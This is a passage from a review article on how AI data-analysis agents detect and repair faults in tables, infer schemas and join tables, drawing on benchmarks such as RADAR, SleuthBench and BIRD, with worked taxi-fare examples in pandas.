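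Dropping the third ride gives 3.27, which is the best available answer if nothing else in the table reveals the fare. Suppose, though, that the table also has columns for the total paid, $33.75, and the tip, $5.00. The missing fare must then be $28.75, and the correct answer is 3.55 again. An agent could recover it with two more lines:

```python
bad = df["fare"] <= 0
df.loc[bad, "fare"] = df.loc[bad, "total"] - df.loc[bad, "tip"]
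```

RADAR includes both situations. In 105 of its damaged tables the right response is to drop rows, and in 102 the model has to derive a value from other cells, for example a body mass index from height and weight. (These counts leave out the formatting faults.)

| Model | Drop, no code | Drop, code | Derive, no code | Derive, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49% | 68% | 48% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 67% | 23% | 31% |
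| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 62% | 51% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 37% | 31% | 36% |

For all four models, code helped much more with dropping rows than with deriving values. Dropping rows is a routine that works on almost any table, and pandas has a built-in command for dropping those with missing values. Gu and colleagues found that agents often applied such routines without identifying what was wrong. To derive a value, an agent must know how the columns of that particular table relate to one another, and no standard command provides that information.

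In a table of Olympic medallists, three gold medallists had an age of −1. GPT-4.1 found all three and rightly decided to fill in their ages from other rows. But it used each athlete's average age across their other gold medals, which they may have won four years earlier or later. Other rows gave the same athlete's age at the same Games, and the agent should have copied that.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to miss because the agent's account of its work sounds careful. GPT-4.1 reported that it had found the invalid ages and filled them from the athletes' own records. Only someone who knew what else was in the table would see the problem.

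### How far code solves the problem of size

Gu and colleagues ran ten of the tasks on tables of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens to measure the effect of length. Accuracy without code fell steadily and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens, while accuracy with code stayed roughly level. Models without code also did better on wide tables than on narrow ones of the same length, which have more rows. They tended to work through the table row by row, so they wrote more text as the number of rows grew, whereas the amount of text hardly changed when models used code.

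These tables are small by office standards. At 171 taxi rides per 8,000 tokens, a 16,000-token table holds about 340 rides, and the model had all of them in its prompt. An agent working with a file of 5,000 or 500,000 rows may see only what its programs print. The stable scores therefore show that code handles the extra arithmetic of a longer table, but not that an agent notices faults equally well in rows it has never read.

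*TableRoute* has some evidence on tables too long for a model to read, where running a program is the only option. Wang and colleagues identified the first error in each of 200 wrong answers on such tables. In 52%, the system had matched the question to the wrong column or value. In another 41%, it had made a mistake in cutting down the table or in the program itself. On short tables, 24% of the wrong answers came from calculation errors, which disappear once a program does the final step.

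### When code makes the answer worse

Writing a program to answer a question about a table depends on the table having a regular shape. *SciTaRC* contains 371 questions about tables from scientific papers, mostly on AI, and leaves the tables in raw LaTeX. In one table, a cell reads "17.7 / 40.5", which combines two different accuracy measures, and headings partway down divide the table into separate experiments. A typical question asks which language one speech model does worst on by the second measure, and which other models do worst on a different language.

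On these tables, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 69% when it reasoned in text and 36% when it wrote a program. The test favours reasoning in text because the tables are short, averaging about 2,500 tokens per question, and because the model wrote its program straight away instead of inspecting the data and revising its code as an agent does. Still, such a large difference is a good reason not to assume that code always helps. GPT-5 reached 77%, the joint highest score, without any code.

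Models aren't very good at choosing between the two approaches either. *TableRoute* (Wang et al.) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about large tables. The model got 67% right when it picked its own method and 70% when it wrote a database query every time. Choosing the better method for each question would have reached 78%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may choose better.

Code also makes it easy to clean data that needs no cleaning. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a clean table of an object's positions over time and asked for its average speed. The program it wrote removed every speed outside a standard statistical range before averaging, even though all the movements were reasonable, so its answer was wrong. The prompt's warning about outliers may have encouraged this, so a user who adds a similar warning to every request could cause the same mistake.

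Running code improves arithmetic only if the model reports what the code printed. In another run, o4-mini's code correctly calculated the average number of nurses employed in higher-paying states as 52,786. The model then redid the calculation without code and submitted 51,738.

### What has changed with newer models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the RADAR test in August and September 2026 with five small and mid-sized models. The scores combine results from clean and damaged tables.

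| Model | No code | Code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27% | 57% |
| Qwen Plus | 12% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 41% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44% | 33% |

Weighted in the same way, o4-mini's 2025 scores come to about 68% with code, higher than any of the five. This doesn't mean that agents have stopped improving, because none of the five is a leading model of autumn 2026, DeepSeek's model ran with its reasoning mode off, and Gu and colleagues set o4-mini to its highest reasoning effort. But a newer and cheaper model with a Python interpreter can still fail on 40% or more of these tables.

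MiniMax probably scored lower with code partly because it failed to follow the submission format, and invalid submissions counted as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to list faulty rows, 207 of its 900 attempts with code were invalid, compared with 8 of 900 without.

Their most useful experiment separates finding a fault from dealing with it. For 154 damaged tables, reviewers recorded each fault that affected the answer, along with the correct repair. Three models then answered the questions from each damaged table as it was, from a copy with the faulty cells marked as errors, and from a copy the reviewers had repaired.

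| Model | Original, code | Faults marked, code | Repaired, code | Repaired, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 47% | 57% | 98% | 29% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47% | 58% | 97% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25% | 34% | 93% | 68% |

Given a repaired table, all three models answered nearly every question correctly with code and far fewer without it, as the last two columns show. Marking the faults gained only 8 to 11 points, and the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero. Repairing the faults added another 39 to 59 points.

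So for these models the main obstacle was deciding what to do with a bad cell, even after someone had pointed it out. The gap may slightly overstate this, because with the repaired tables the models were also told to make no further changes, which would have stopped them from removing good data. But another result supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen Plus inspect each table five times, with the rows in a different order each time, then gave it the combined list of suspected faults and detailed written instructions for handling them. In the 111 cases where the list included every faulty row, the model still got 39 answers wrong.

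With that help, Qwen Plus scored 92% on clean tables, 72% on inconsistent formats and 69% on outliers. It scored 57% on missing values, 53% on contradictions and 47% on bad values. In 2025, o4-mini also did worst on those last three types when using code.

Many of the remaining errors are silent. In September 2026, Yan and colleagues examined data agents' answers on three benchmarks of longer analyses, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the substantive answers from DS-STAR, an existing agent, 42% contained a silent error. The rate was 28% for the team's own system, which checks its data and results as it goes. These benchmarks test more than messy data, so the rates don't apply to RADAR's tables.

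The table below sorts the failures by how much code helped. The figures are for o4-mini on RADAR, first without code and then with it, unless another model or benchmark is listed.

| Failure | Effect of code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on clean tables | Fixed | 83% to 100% |
| Lower accuracy on longer tables | Fixed up to 16,000 tokens | Near zero without code at that length, stable with it |
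| Outliers | Partly fixed | 56% to 83% |
| Rows that should be dropped | Partly fixed | 49% to 68% |
| Inconsistent formats | Partly fixed | 74% to 79%; GPT-4.1, 28% to 74% |
| Missing values | Depends on the model | 49% to 51%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% to 74% |
| Contradictions | Mostly not fixed | 32% to 41% |
| Bad values and placeholders | Not fixed | 59% to 55% |
| Values to derive from other cells | Not fixed | 48% to 45% |
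| Wrong column or value chosen | Not fixed | 52% of wrong answers on *TableRoute*'s longest tables |

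## Do agents notice faults that nobody has pointed out?

Agents notice many obvious faults on their own, but they miss others that they could have found if told to look. Few people who upload a spreadsheet add a warning like the one Gu and colleagues put in RADAR's prompt, since anyone who knew about a fault would probably fix it first. Users therefore need an agent that can find faults and also checks for them without being asked.

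### The same damaged tables with and without a warning

Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft measured the effect of a warning by giving models the same damaged tables with two prompts. Both prompts tell the model to study the table's structure and content. The second adds one sentence telling it to correct any inconsistencies, such as shifted rows or columns, before starting the analysis. That sentence doesn't reveal whether the table has a fault, or which one.

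The team posted a first version with 50 questions in January 2026, then built a set of 506 and ran newer models on it in May. The larger set starts from 500 questions in WikiTableQuestions. A program damaged the tables in nine ways, and Claude Opus 4.5 and five human annotators removed every case where the damage made the answer unrecoverable or did not affect the calculation. In the remaining tables, a careful reader can restore the original, and the correct answer is unchanged. So the right response is always to repair the table, whereas in RADAR it was often to drop a row.

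Claude Opus 4.6, given the table as text and a Python interpreter, answered 88% of the questions correctly on intact tables. Both of the leading models in the test scored lower on damaged tables.

| Set-up, with the table as text | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No code, no warning | 72% | 61% |
| No code, warning | 76% | 64% |
| Code, no warning | 79% | 65% |
| Code, warning | 84% | 74% |

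The team also tested the models with images of the tables and with the file alone. Across all ten set-ups without a warning, the two models averaged 68%, and the best result was 79%.

The damage lowered the score of Opus 4.6 with code by about 9 points, and the warning restored more than half of that loss. The warning contained no information about the particular table, so the model must already have been able to make those repairs. GPT-5.4 with code gained 9 points from the warning, about twice what it had gained from code alone. Both models gained less from the warning when they had no code, perhaps because a warned model can use Python to look for faults.

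An older model, GPT-5.1 with code, shows the same pattern more sharply. In the January version, it correctly answered 5 of 28 questions on tables with structural distortions without a warning and 15 with one, but its score on semantic distortions fell from 19 to 16 out of 22. Some of the weaker models did worse overall when warned. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the warning and the models' training to work directly on the table.

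These scores may understate how often the models noticed a fault. Both prompts ask for a direct answer with no partial solutions, and only an exact match with the correct answer counts. An agent that wrote "the fares seem to be in the wrong rows, please check" would have scored zero, although many users would be grateful for that reply.

### Why a shifted column is so hard

The warning's effect depends heavily on the fault. These scores are for text input with code, first without the warning and then with it.

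| Fault | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters, such as S for 5 | 101 | 79% to 91% | 64% to 79% |
| Stray characters in a cell | 38 | 95% to 95% | 89% to 95% |
| Values that don't fit their label | 32 | 75% to 81% | 53% to 69% |
| Commas and decimal points swapped | 70 | 90% to 91% | 74% to 86% |
| Cells or rows run together | 95 | 67% to 75% | 57% to 65% |
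| One record split across two rows | 31 | 87% to 94% | 94% to 90% |
| Footnote marks or notes in cells | 22 | 77% to 82% | 68% to 64% |
| Values moved sideways, under the wrong heading | 56 | 100% to 100% | 73% to 91% |
| Values moved up or down, into the wrong row | 61 | 52% to 57% | 36% to 36% |

Opus 4.6 solved every question in which values had moved sideways, even without a warning, but little more than half of those in which values had moved up or down. A sideways move puts a pickup time under "miles", so a single cell is enough to show that something is wrong. In a vertical shift, every value stays under the right heading. Suppose the fares of the three taxi rides slip down one row:

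| Ride | Miles | Fare ($) |
|---|---|---|
| R001 | 5.3 | |
| R002 | 8.2 | 18.50 |
| R003 | 7.0 | 25.00 |
| | | 28.75 |

Each fare is a real fare and each distance is a real distance, but they are in the wrong pairs. A program that checks types or looks for outliers will find nothing, and the fares still add up to $72.25. The average fare per mile comes out wrong unless the agent first moves the fares back up:

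```python
# Calculate from the shifted table
(df["fare"] / df["miles"]).mean()            # 2.91

# Move the fares up one row first
(df["fare"].shift(-1) / df["miles"]).mean()  # 3.55
```

The repair takes one short command, but the agent first has to realise that the blank at the top and the extra fare at the bottom have the same cause, which is the hard part. If it treats them as two ordinary missing values and drops both rows, as often worked on RADAR, it gets 2.91 and deletes the only evidence of the shift. In the January version, Dutta and colleagues saw models remove or ignore empty cells and misaligned columns in this way instead of restoring the layout.

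The evidence can also be missing from the start. If the last fare had moved to the empty cell at the top, the table would have no blanks and the code would print 3.75, which looks just as reasonable as 3.55. But a shift doesn't change the answers to some questions. Total fares divided by total miles is $3.52 whichever row each fare is in.

Vertical shifts stayed difficult in every set-up. Without a warning, the best score was 57%, from Opus 4.6 with the file uploaded and no preview in the prompt. With a warning, the same set-up reached 70% (43 of 61 questions), well above the 57% for text input with code. The difference may arise because a model with no preview has to inspect the file first, though with so few questions some of it could be chance. GPT-5.4 never scored above 43%.

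Dutta and colleagues suspect that training is to blame, because it encourages models to infer a table's meaning from its headings and first few rows. A vertical shift only becomes clear when the model considers the whole table's layout, and it rarely causes a crash that would make the agent look again.

The team tried to teach two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-4B, to check tables for faults. The training examples mixed damaged tables with intact ones so that the models would also learn when to leave a table alone. Each worked answer started with a check of whether the table made sense, followed by the calculation and a conclusion. Steps for reporting and repairing a fault were added only where the fault affected the answer. The training helped, but unevenly. The test tables contained the same nine kinds of damage as the training tables, so the test didn't measure whether the models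 would notice a new kind of fault.

General training on tables seems to help little with this problem. TableGPT2, a small model trained specifically for table work, solved 7% of the vertical shifts both with and without the warning.

### When the question gives the fault away

In *SLEUTHBENCH*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models can find a problem they know exists. The team took six public tables on subjects such as bike rentals, house prices and road traffic, cut each to 1,000 rows, and used a program to plant a known pattern in each one. A separate program confirmed that the pattern was detectable. Because the pattern is new, a model can't answer from memory of the original table.

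Some questions are about faults in the data. In one type, the program replaces a few entries in a column with a label such as "Not reported", and the agent must say which label stands for missing values. In another, the program alters the outcome in a few rows, and the agent must list those rows. The question includes the number of altered rows. Other questions are about how the columns shape an outcome, such as which column has a middle value at which the outcome peaks. Every agent could run Python, and in some runs it also received precomputed statistics.

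| Model | Data faults, Python | Effects on the outcome, Python | Effects on the outcome, Python and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 19% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 30% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86% | 45% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86% | 52% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 34% | 53% |
| All | 84% | 42% | 68% |

The 84% for data faults is a good result, but it measures how well an agent can locate a fault after someone else has established that there is one. Every table contains a planted problem, so a model loses no points by always reporting one. In one type of question, the model has to judge whether there is enough evidence to tell two groups apart, and the program makes one group so small that there isn't. A model could get all of those questions right by always answering that there isn't enough evidence.

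Jia and colleagues worded each question in two ways, one for data scientists and one for business users. The models did slightly better on data faults with the business wording (87% against 81%). But the business questions often reveal just as much about the fault, so this result doesn't show that vague requests are good enough. In one, the user explains that a yes-or-no column already marks certain records for review, then asks which column it is. Even in the vaguest, the user names the column to check and asks whether any of its labels need attention.

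Questions about effects on the outcome were harder because the agent had to choose both the columns and the method of analysis. In one traffic table, the program had raised the traffic volume when exactly one of two columns, month and temperature, was above its median, and lowered it otherwise. Neither column shows this pattern by itself, because the increases and decreases cancel out. GPT-5.6 Luna tried several measures in Python and chose month and weather description instead. That pair has 336 possible combinations for 1,000 rows, about three rows each, so large differences between them can easily arise by chance.

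With the precomputed statistics, Luna compared six charts of how pairs of columns act together and picked the right pair. The statistics include summaries, correlations, outlier reports and the results of an explainable boosting machine, a model that predicts the outcome by adding up a separate curve for each column and a joint effect for some pairs.

A Python program can calculate all of this from the same table, so the extra help was mainly that someone else had chosen what to calculate. The help was also unusually well suited to the test, because most of the questions ask about single-column curves or pairs of columns, which this kind of boosting machine displays. The wording of the questions mattered too. For questions worded in business terms, accuracy on these effects rose from 33% to 65%, which nearly closed the gap with the technical wording.

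The statistics made no real difference to the agents' results on data faults, where correct answers went from 382 to 383 out of 456. The agents could probably produce the relevant summaries themselves once they knew what kind of fault to look for.

### When nobody asks

The data analysis software company Posit (2026) built a test called bluffbench2 in which the user never mentions a problem. The agent works through an ordinary session in the programming language R, loading a file and making a few plots and tables. It then has to draw a plot in which a data fault is visible. In one example, most cholesterol values in a set of patient records are scattered as expected, but those from one study site lie exactly on a line because somebody filled them in with a formula. Other faults include stuck sensors, swapped columns and mixed units.

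An agent gets full marks if it mentions the fault after drawing the plot, and half marks if it does so only when the user asks what it sees. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the best score, 16%. Fable 5 had found 86% of the data faults in Jia and colleagues' tables.

The missing question doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if every one of those marks was a half mark, the best agents noticed the fault in only 32% of the plots after the user had asked them to look. Posit concludes that the models mostly can't see such subtle patterns, because they reliably reported the same kinds of fault when Posit made the faults more obvious. Looking at an image is also a different task from running checks on the numbers.

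But the agents' habits probably played some part. They sometimes added a fitted trend line to a plot without being asked. When they did, they were much less likely to mention the fault. A trend line summarises the data before anyone has looked at it, and can draw attention away from anomalous points.

Agents have become much better at reporting obvious surprises. The first bluffbench used plots that contradict expectations, such as one showing trees whose trunks get thinner again as they grow taller. Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 9%, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 scored 33%, and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 scored 73% (Couch 2026, *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*). The results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on damaged tables may therefore understate how well newer models report conspicuous faults.

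A study of medical data shows more clearly that an agent may be able to run a check but not do so until told. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The agent chose suitable statistical models, but on its own it never ran the standard checks of whether the data met the models' assumptions. When the researchers told it to check, in 17 of 18 attempts it ran one of these tests, which looks for explanatory columns that carry nearly the same information.

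The published human analysis of the same records also treated measurements from the same patient as unrelated, and several of its variables violated an assumption of the model. An agent that skips checks may therefore be copying a common human practice. People are also more likely to overlook things when they have a specific question in mind. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) recounts an experiment by Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher in which a plot of the data showed an obvious picture of a gorilla. Students who had a hypothesis to test were much less likely to notice it than students who explored the data freely. Most people who upload a spreadsheet to an agent also ask a specific question.

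### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer, but they also control which faults an agent meets. Dutta and colleagues' program produced 3,891 damaged tables, and a selection step removed 87% of them. Every fault in the remaining tables affects the answer and can be repaired. In real files, many faults don't affect the answer, and others can't be repaired.

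The overall score of 84% also depends on the mix of faults in the test. With text, code and a warning, Opus 4.6 would score 100% if every fault were a sideways shift and 57% if every fault were a vertical shift. Nobody knows how common each is in real files, so the 84% isn't an estimate of how often the model would succeed in an office. The choice of tables may also have favoured Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4, because an earlier Claude model decided which damaged tables were still readable.

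Jia and colleagues based some of their patterns on real cases. One is modeled on pneumonia records in which patients with asthma were less likely to die, apparently because hospitals had sent them to intensive care sooner. Other patterns are more artificial, such as a column that marks every corrupted row and no others.

The faults that cause real losses can be harder to see than planted ones. The cases that Thorne and Collins collected include a missing minus sign at the investment company Fidelity in 1995 and, in 2024, a mistyped date that led to a loss of roughly $92 million for Norway's sovereign wealth fund. A wrong date is still a valid date, so it stands out less than an S in place of a 5 in a column of numbers. Some harmful files contain no wrong values. In 2022, a spreadsheet from Britain's Ministry of Defence had hidden rows that exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants.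 Neither the distorted tables nor SleuthBench tests whether an agent would mention hidden rows before someone sends the file on.

*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, comes closer to natural conditions by using real datasets with hazards that an analyst could meet in ordinary work. For example, an agent that calculates the past returns of the S&P 500 share index has to avoid counting only the companies still in it, because that leaves out the ones that failed. Only some versions of a task name a hazard in the prompt.

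Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, mentioned 76% of the hazards that the prompt had named and 57% of those that it hadn't. When Chen and Arifuzzaman added a planning step before the work and a review after it, neither with any information about the particular hazards, the rates rose to 93% and 74%. Making the agent more careful in general therefore helped with both kinds of hazard but did not narrow the gap between them. The scoring program looked for keywords in the agent's answer, so the rates measure how often the agent mentioned a hazard, not how well it handled it.

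Some hazards were much easier to notice than others. Haiku 4.5 missed the need to convert units in only 1 of 19 runs, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 never missed it. But when a dataset's documentation described a different format from the one in the file, Sonnet failed to mention the mismatch in 18 of 19 runs, and Haiku failed to mention it in all 18 of its runs.

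## Can agents work out what columns mean and how tables fit together?

Agents are usually good at working out a schema when the columns have readable names and the tables are documented. They do much worse with company databases, where names are cryptic and staff may never have written down what they mean. Running code helps most with joins, because a program can test whether two tables fit together but often can't determine what a column means.

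Schema inference involves four tasks.

| Task | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the headings and the data in an irregular sheet | A title and two rows of headings come before the first taxi ride | Share of questions about the sheet answered correctly |
| Label a column's meaning and unit | "dist" holds distances in miles | F1 of the labels |
| Match columns between two sources | "STCEG" in one customer list is "Tax Number" in another | Share of correct matches found |
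| Find the keys that join tables | The driver number in the list of rides refers to a list of drivers | Precision, recall and F1 of the proposed joins |

Precision is the share of a model's proposals that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

### Finding the table inside the sheet

Suppose the taxi company's spreadsheet starts with a title, a blank row and two rows of headings, and has a subtotal after each day's rides. An agent has to work out where the headings end and which rows are rides. If it mistakes the subtotals for rides, its program counts every fare twice.

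In *SheetBrain*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) built an agent that works out a sheet's layout before calculating anything. The model first reads up to 10,000 tokens of the file, with each cell's position and a note wherever cells are merged. It then describes the layout and the parts relevant to the question. In one example, it identified that each user's data filled a block of several rows, so the program had to process the sheet block by block. The model then writes and runs Python, and a final stage checks the answer and can send it back.

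RealHiTBench is a set of questions about real tables whose headings have several levels. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 70.0% on it by reading the tables as text. SheetBrain, which adds a mapping stage, code execution and a checking stage, scored 78.3% with the same model. Without the mapping and checking stages it scored 73.3%, so running code added about 3 points and the other two stages added 5. On 20 questions about very large sheets, GPT-4.1 alone got one right and SheetBrain got 11. These scores measure how often the final answer was right, so they are only indirect evidence of how often the agent found the headings.

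Even a tidy-looking table may need rearranging. *BI-Agent and BI-Bench* (Hu, Tok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales table with a column for each month and a budget table with a single "Month" column. An agent can't join them by month until it has turned the sales table's month headings into values in a single column. Models often missed the need for this kind of step or wrote faulty code for it.

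### Labelling a column

In column type annotation, a model chooses a label for each column from a fixed list. The prompt usually contains the column names, a few sample rows and the list of labels. *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering* (Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on public sports tables and on 100 widely used tables from a customer of the business software company SAP. The table below gives the F1 scores of two models from 2024.

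| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Public sports tables | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| SAP tables, 200 possible labels | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| SAP tables, all 5,089 labels | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| SAP tables, including columns the customer had added | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The scores on the sports tables are inflated because that benchmark's labels come from the column names, which the models could see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.66 on the sports tables without the names, but only 0.05 on the SAP tables, so the gap between public and company data was still very large.

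Company tables are hard because they are large and have many missing values. The median SAP table had 46 columns and 473,038 rows, while the median table in each of four public collections had at most 21 columns and 33 rows. On average, 43% of the SAP cells were empty, compared with 7% to 12% in the public tables, and other SAP cells held dummy values such as 00000. *BenchPress* (2025) describes similar gaps at the chip company Intel, where the data warehouse covers millions of devices but many fields are partly or entirely blank.

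The models relied mostly on the column names. When Bodensohn and colleagues removed every value from the SAP tables but left the names, the scores hardly changed. Relying on names works poorly when they are as cryptic as "STCEG", but the models had little else to use because they were given only three random rows of each table and couldn't run code. An agent could list every value in a column. Newer models may also recognize more of SAP's standard names, which are publicly documented, but they can't have learned the names that a customer made up.

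Even the older models did better when they labelled one column at a time with the other columns still in the prompt. GPT-4o's F1 on the SAP tables rose from 0.27 to 0.52. The cost rose from $4.37 to $53.85, which is modest for 100 tables but would add up across the thousands in the customer's system.

Some private data is much easier. *Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks* (2024) tested labelling on 1,187 private tables about concerts, shows and other events, with only 34 possible labels. Scores were about 10% lower than on public data. Event tables look much the same whoever owns them, so a model can recognise a venue or a ticket price without knowing the company.

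Related tables can help an agent work out what an abbreviated column name means. "Dist" probably means distance in a table of trips and district in a table of addresses. *Columbo* (2025), a system for expanding such names, therefore has a model sort a database's tables into topics and uses the topics as context.

A label can be correct without specifying the unit. One of the SAP labels is "Amount Difference in Local Currency", which doesn't identify the currency. In the taxi table, a half-hour ride has a "dist" of 5.3, which gives an average speed of 10.6 miles or kilometres per hour. Both are plausible in city traffic, so the speed isn't enough to determine the unit.

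### Matching columns between two sources

When two companies merge their customer lists, someone has to decide which columns correspond. Two databases with 1,000 columns each have a million possible pairs, far too many for a language model to consider one by one. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, in which a method that needs less computing power proposes a few candidates for each column and a language model ranks them. But the model can't choose a match that the first method missed.

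*Schemora* (2025) follows this pattern. It looks for candidates with semantic search, which can find columns with similar meanings even when their names share no letters. Tests in which the model ranked columns without this search showed that it was essential to good results.

Bodensohn and colleagues tested column matching on a realistic merger of two companies' customer data. One company had a table with 15 SAP columns, such as "KUNNR" and "NAME1", and the other had two tables with readable headings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 93% of the correct matches, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 found 80%, and GPT-4o-mini found 47%. These results are much better than the labelling scores, probably because one company's columns had readable names and there were few columns to choose from.

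One company kept the address in a single column, while the other split it across several. Some models failed to match the SAP column "LAND1", which holds the country, to the address. But they filled in the country correctly when they later merged the records and saw three sample rows. An agent that looks at values as well as column names can therefore correct some of its own matching errors.

Errors in earlier steps carried over into the merged table. GPT-4o filled in 90% of the table's cells correctly when Bodensohn and colleagues gave it correct results from those steps, but only 70% when it had to use its own results.

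### Finding the keys that join tables

A primary key is a column that identifies each row, such as the driver number in a list of drivers. A foreign key is a column in another table that refers to it, such as the driver number beside each ride. *LAKEGEN* (2025) gives a formal version of this relationship, with two conditions that a program can test:

- No value occurs twice in the primary key.
- Every value in the foreign key also occurs in the primary key.

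Two columns can meet both conditions and still be unrelated. If a company numbers its drivers from 1 to 40 and its cars from 1 to 900, every driver number is also a car number. A program could then wrongly join each ride to the car whose number matches the driver's. Hu and colleagues report that business databases often have ID columns with overlapping ranges, which lead to false matches.

Good methods therefore combine several kinds of evidence. *DBAutoDoc* (2026) starts from names, so a column called "CustomerID" leads it to look for a customer table. It then uses strict rules to discard impossible candidate links, which removed about 75% of the false ones and none of the correct ones. It scores the remaining links, basing 40% of the score on overlap between the values, 20% on similarity between the names, and the rest on how many distinct values each column has, whether the target is a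 primary key, and how many cells are blank.

Dirty data makes the task harder, because one mistyped driver number breaks the rule that every foreign key value must occur in the primary key. *LLM-FK* (2026), a system of several language model agents that look for foreign keys, can work with methods that tolerate some mismatches. Many companies also don't maintain their keys consistently. In *Making Databases Searchable with Deep Context* (2026), the accuracy of a system that infers joins varied greatly between databases. The hardest were the company databases in the BEAVER benchmark, which had few reliable keys.

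### A join that counts fares twice

Suppose the taxi company wants its total fares by depot. One table lists the rides and another lists the drivers. Driver D1 moved from the North depot to the South depot in January 2026, so the driver table has two rows for D1.

| Ride | Driver | Fare ($) |
|---|---|---|
| R001 | D1 | 18.50 |
| R002 | D2 | 25.00 |
| R003 | D1 | 28.75 |

| Driver | Depot | Since |
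|---|---|---|
| D1 | North | 2023 |
| D1 | South | 2026 |
| D2 | East | 2024 |

A join pairs each ride with every matching row in the list of drivers, so both of D1's rides appear twice. The program outputs $47.25 for North, $47.25 for South and $25.00 for East. These add up to $119.50, but the passengers paid only $72.25.

```python
# Runs without error, but counts two fares twice
joined = rides.merge(drivers, on="driver")
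joined["fare"].sum()           # 119.50 instead of 72.25

# Is each driver listed only once?
drivers["driver"].is_unique    # False

# Did the join add rows?
len(rides), len(joined)        # 3 and 5

# Stop with an error if a driver is listed twice
rides.merge(drivers, on="driver", validate="many_to_one")
```

Each of these checks takes one line. Testing whether the key is unique is more reliable than counting rows, because the row count can be right by accident. If one ride appears twice and another drops out because its driver isn't in the list, the row count stays the same. Comparing total fares before and after the join would usually catch that too.

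An agent that finds the duplicate can still repair it wrongly. It has to understand that "Since" is the date a driver joined a depot, and use the row that was valid on the day of the ride. If it chooses the obvious fix of keeping only the first row for each driver, the total is $72.25 again and all the checks pass, but if the rides took place in March 2026, the program has credited D1's fares to the wrong depot.

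A wrong query can also pass every check because of the data it runs on. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a model was asked how much a customer spends on an average book order, and its query averaged the prices of individual items instead of the order totals. The answer was right only because each order contained one item, and it would be wrong once an order included two books. In a trial run of the company's training method, 32.8% of the queries that produced the right result were not fully equivalent to the correct query.

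### What the database benchmarks measure

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Text-to-SQL benchmarks give a model a question in English and check the result of the query it writes. The model has to choose the right columns and joins, so these benchmarks test schema inference indirectly.

On BIRD, one of the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks, data engineers and database students score 92.96%, according to BIRD's own leaderboard. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported in June 2026 that Google's system scored 80.0%, compared with about 73% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6. Thinking Machines puts the newer GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s. Its own specially trained model scored 92.97% using the most common result of 16 attempts. That score isn't directly comparable with the human one,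 because the model answered a corrected set of questions and the human score comes from BIRD's original set.

The databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* often have more than 1,000 columns. By the end of May 2026, the best system had scored 90.3% on Spider 2.0-Snow, the version with the most systems on record. A basic agent from May 2025 that used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.8%. But Spider 2.0-Snow comes with well-prepared descriptions of its databases, and many companies don't have such descriptions for their own.

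Many of the benchmarks' reference answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent to look for suspicious questions and answers, and database experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions in BIRD's smaller test set and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries.

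The most common cause was that the people who wrote the reference query had misunderstood the data or the schema. This happened in 31% of all the BIRD questions and 36% of all the Spider ones. In four of the Spider queries, joins or similar operations had multiplied the rows, much as in the taxi example. These rates are the best available sign of how hard people find schema inference, although professionals working with their own company's tables would presumably do better.

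Jin and Zhu also checked 100 BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them, and retested 16 systems. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. A gap of a few points on the original leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. XLANG Lab updated its reference queries after the audit, so it may have fixed some of the Spider errors before the 90.3% score.

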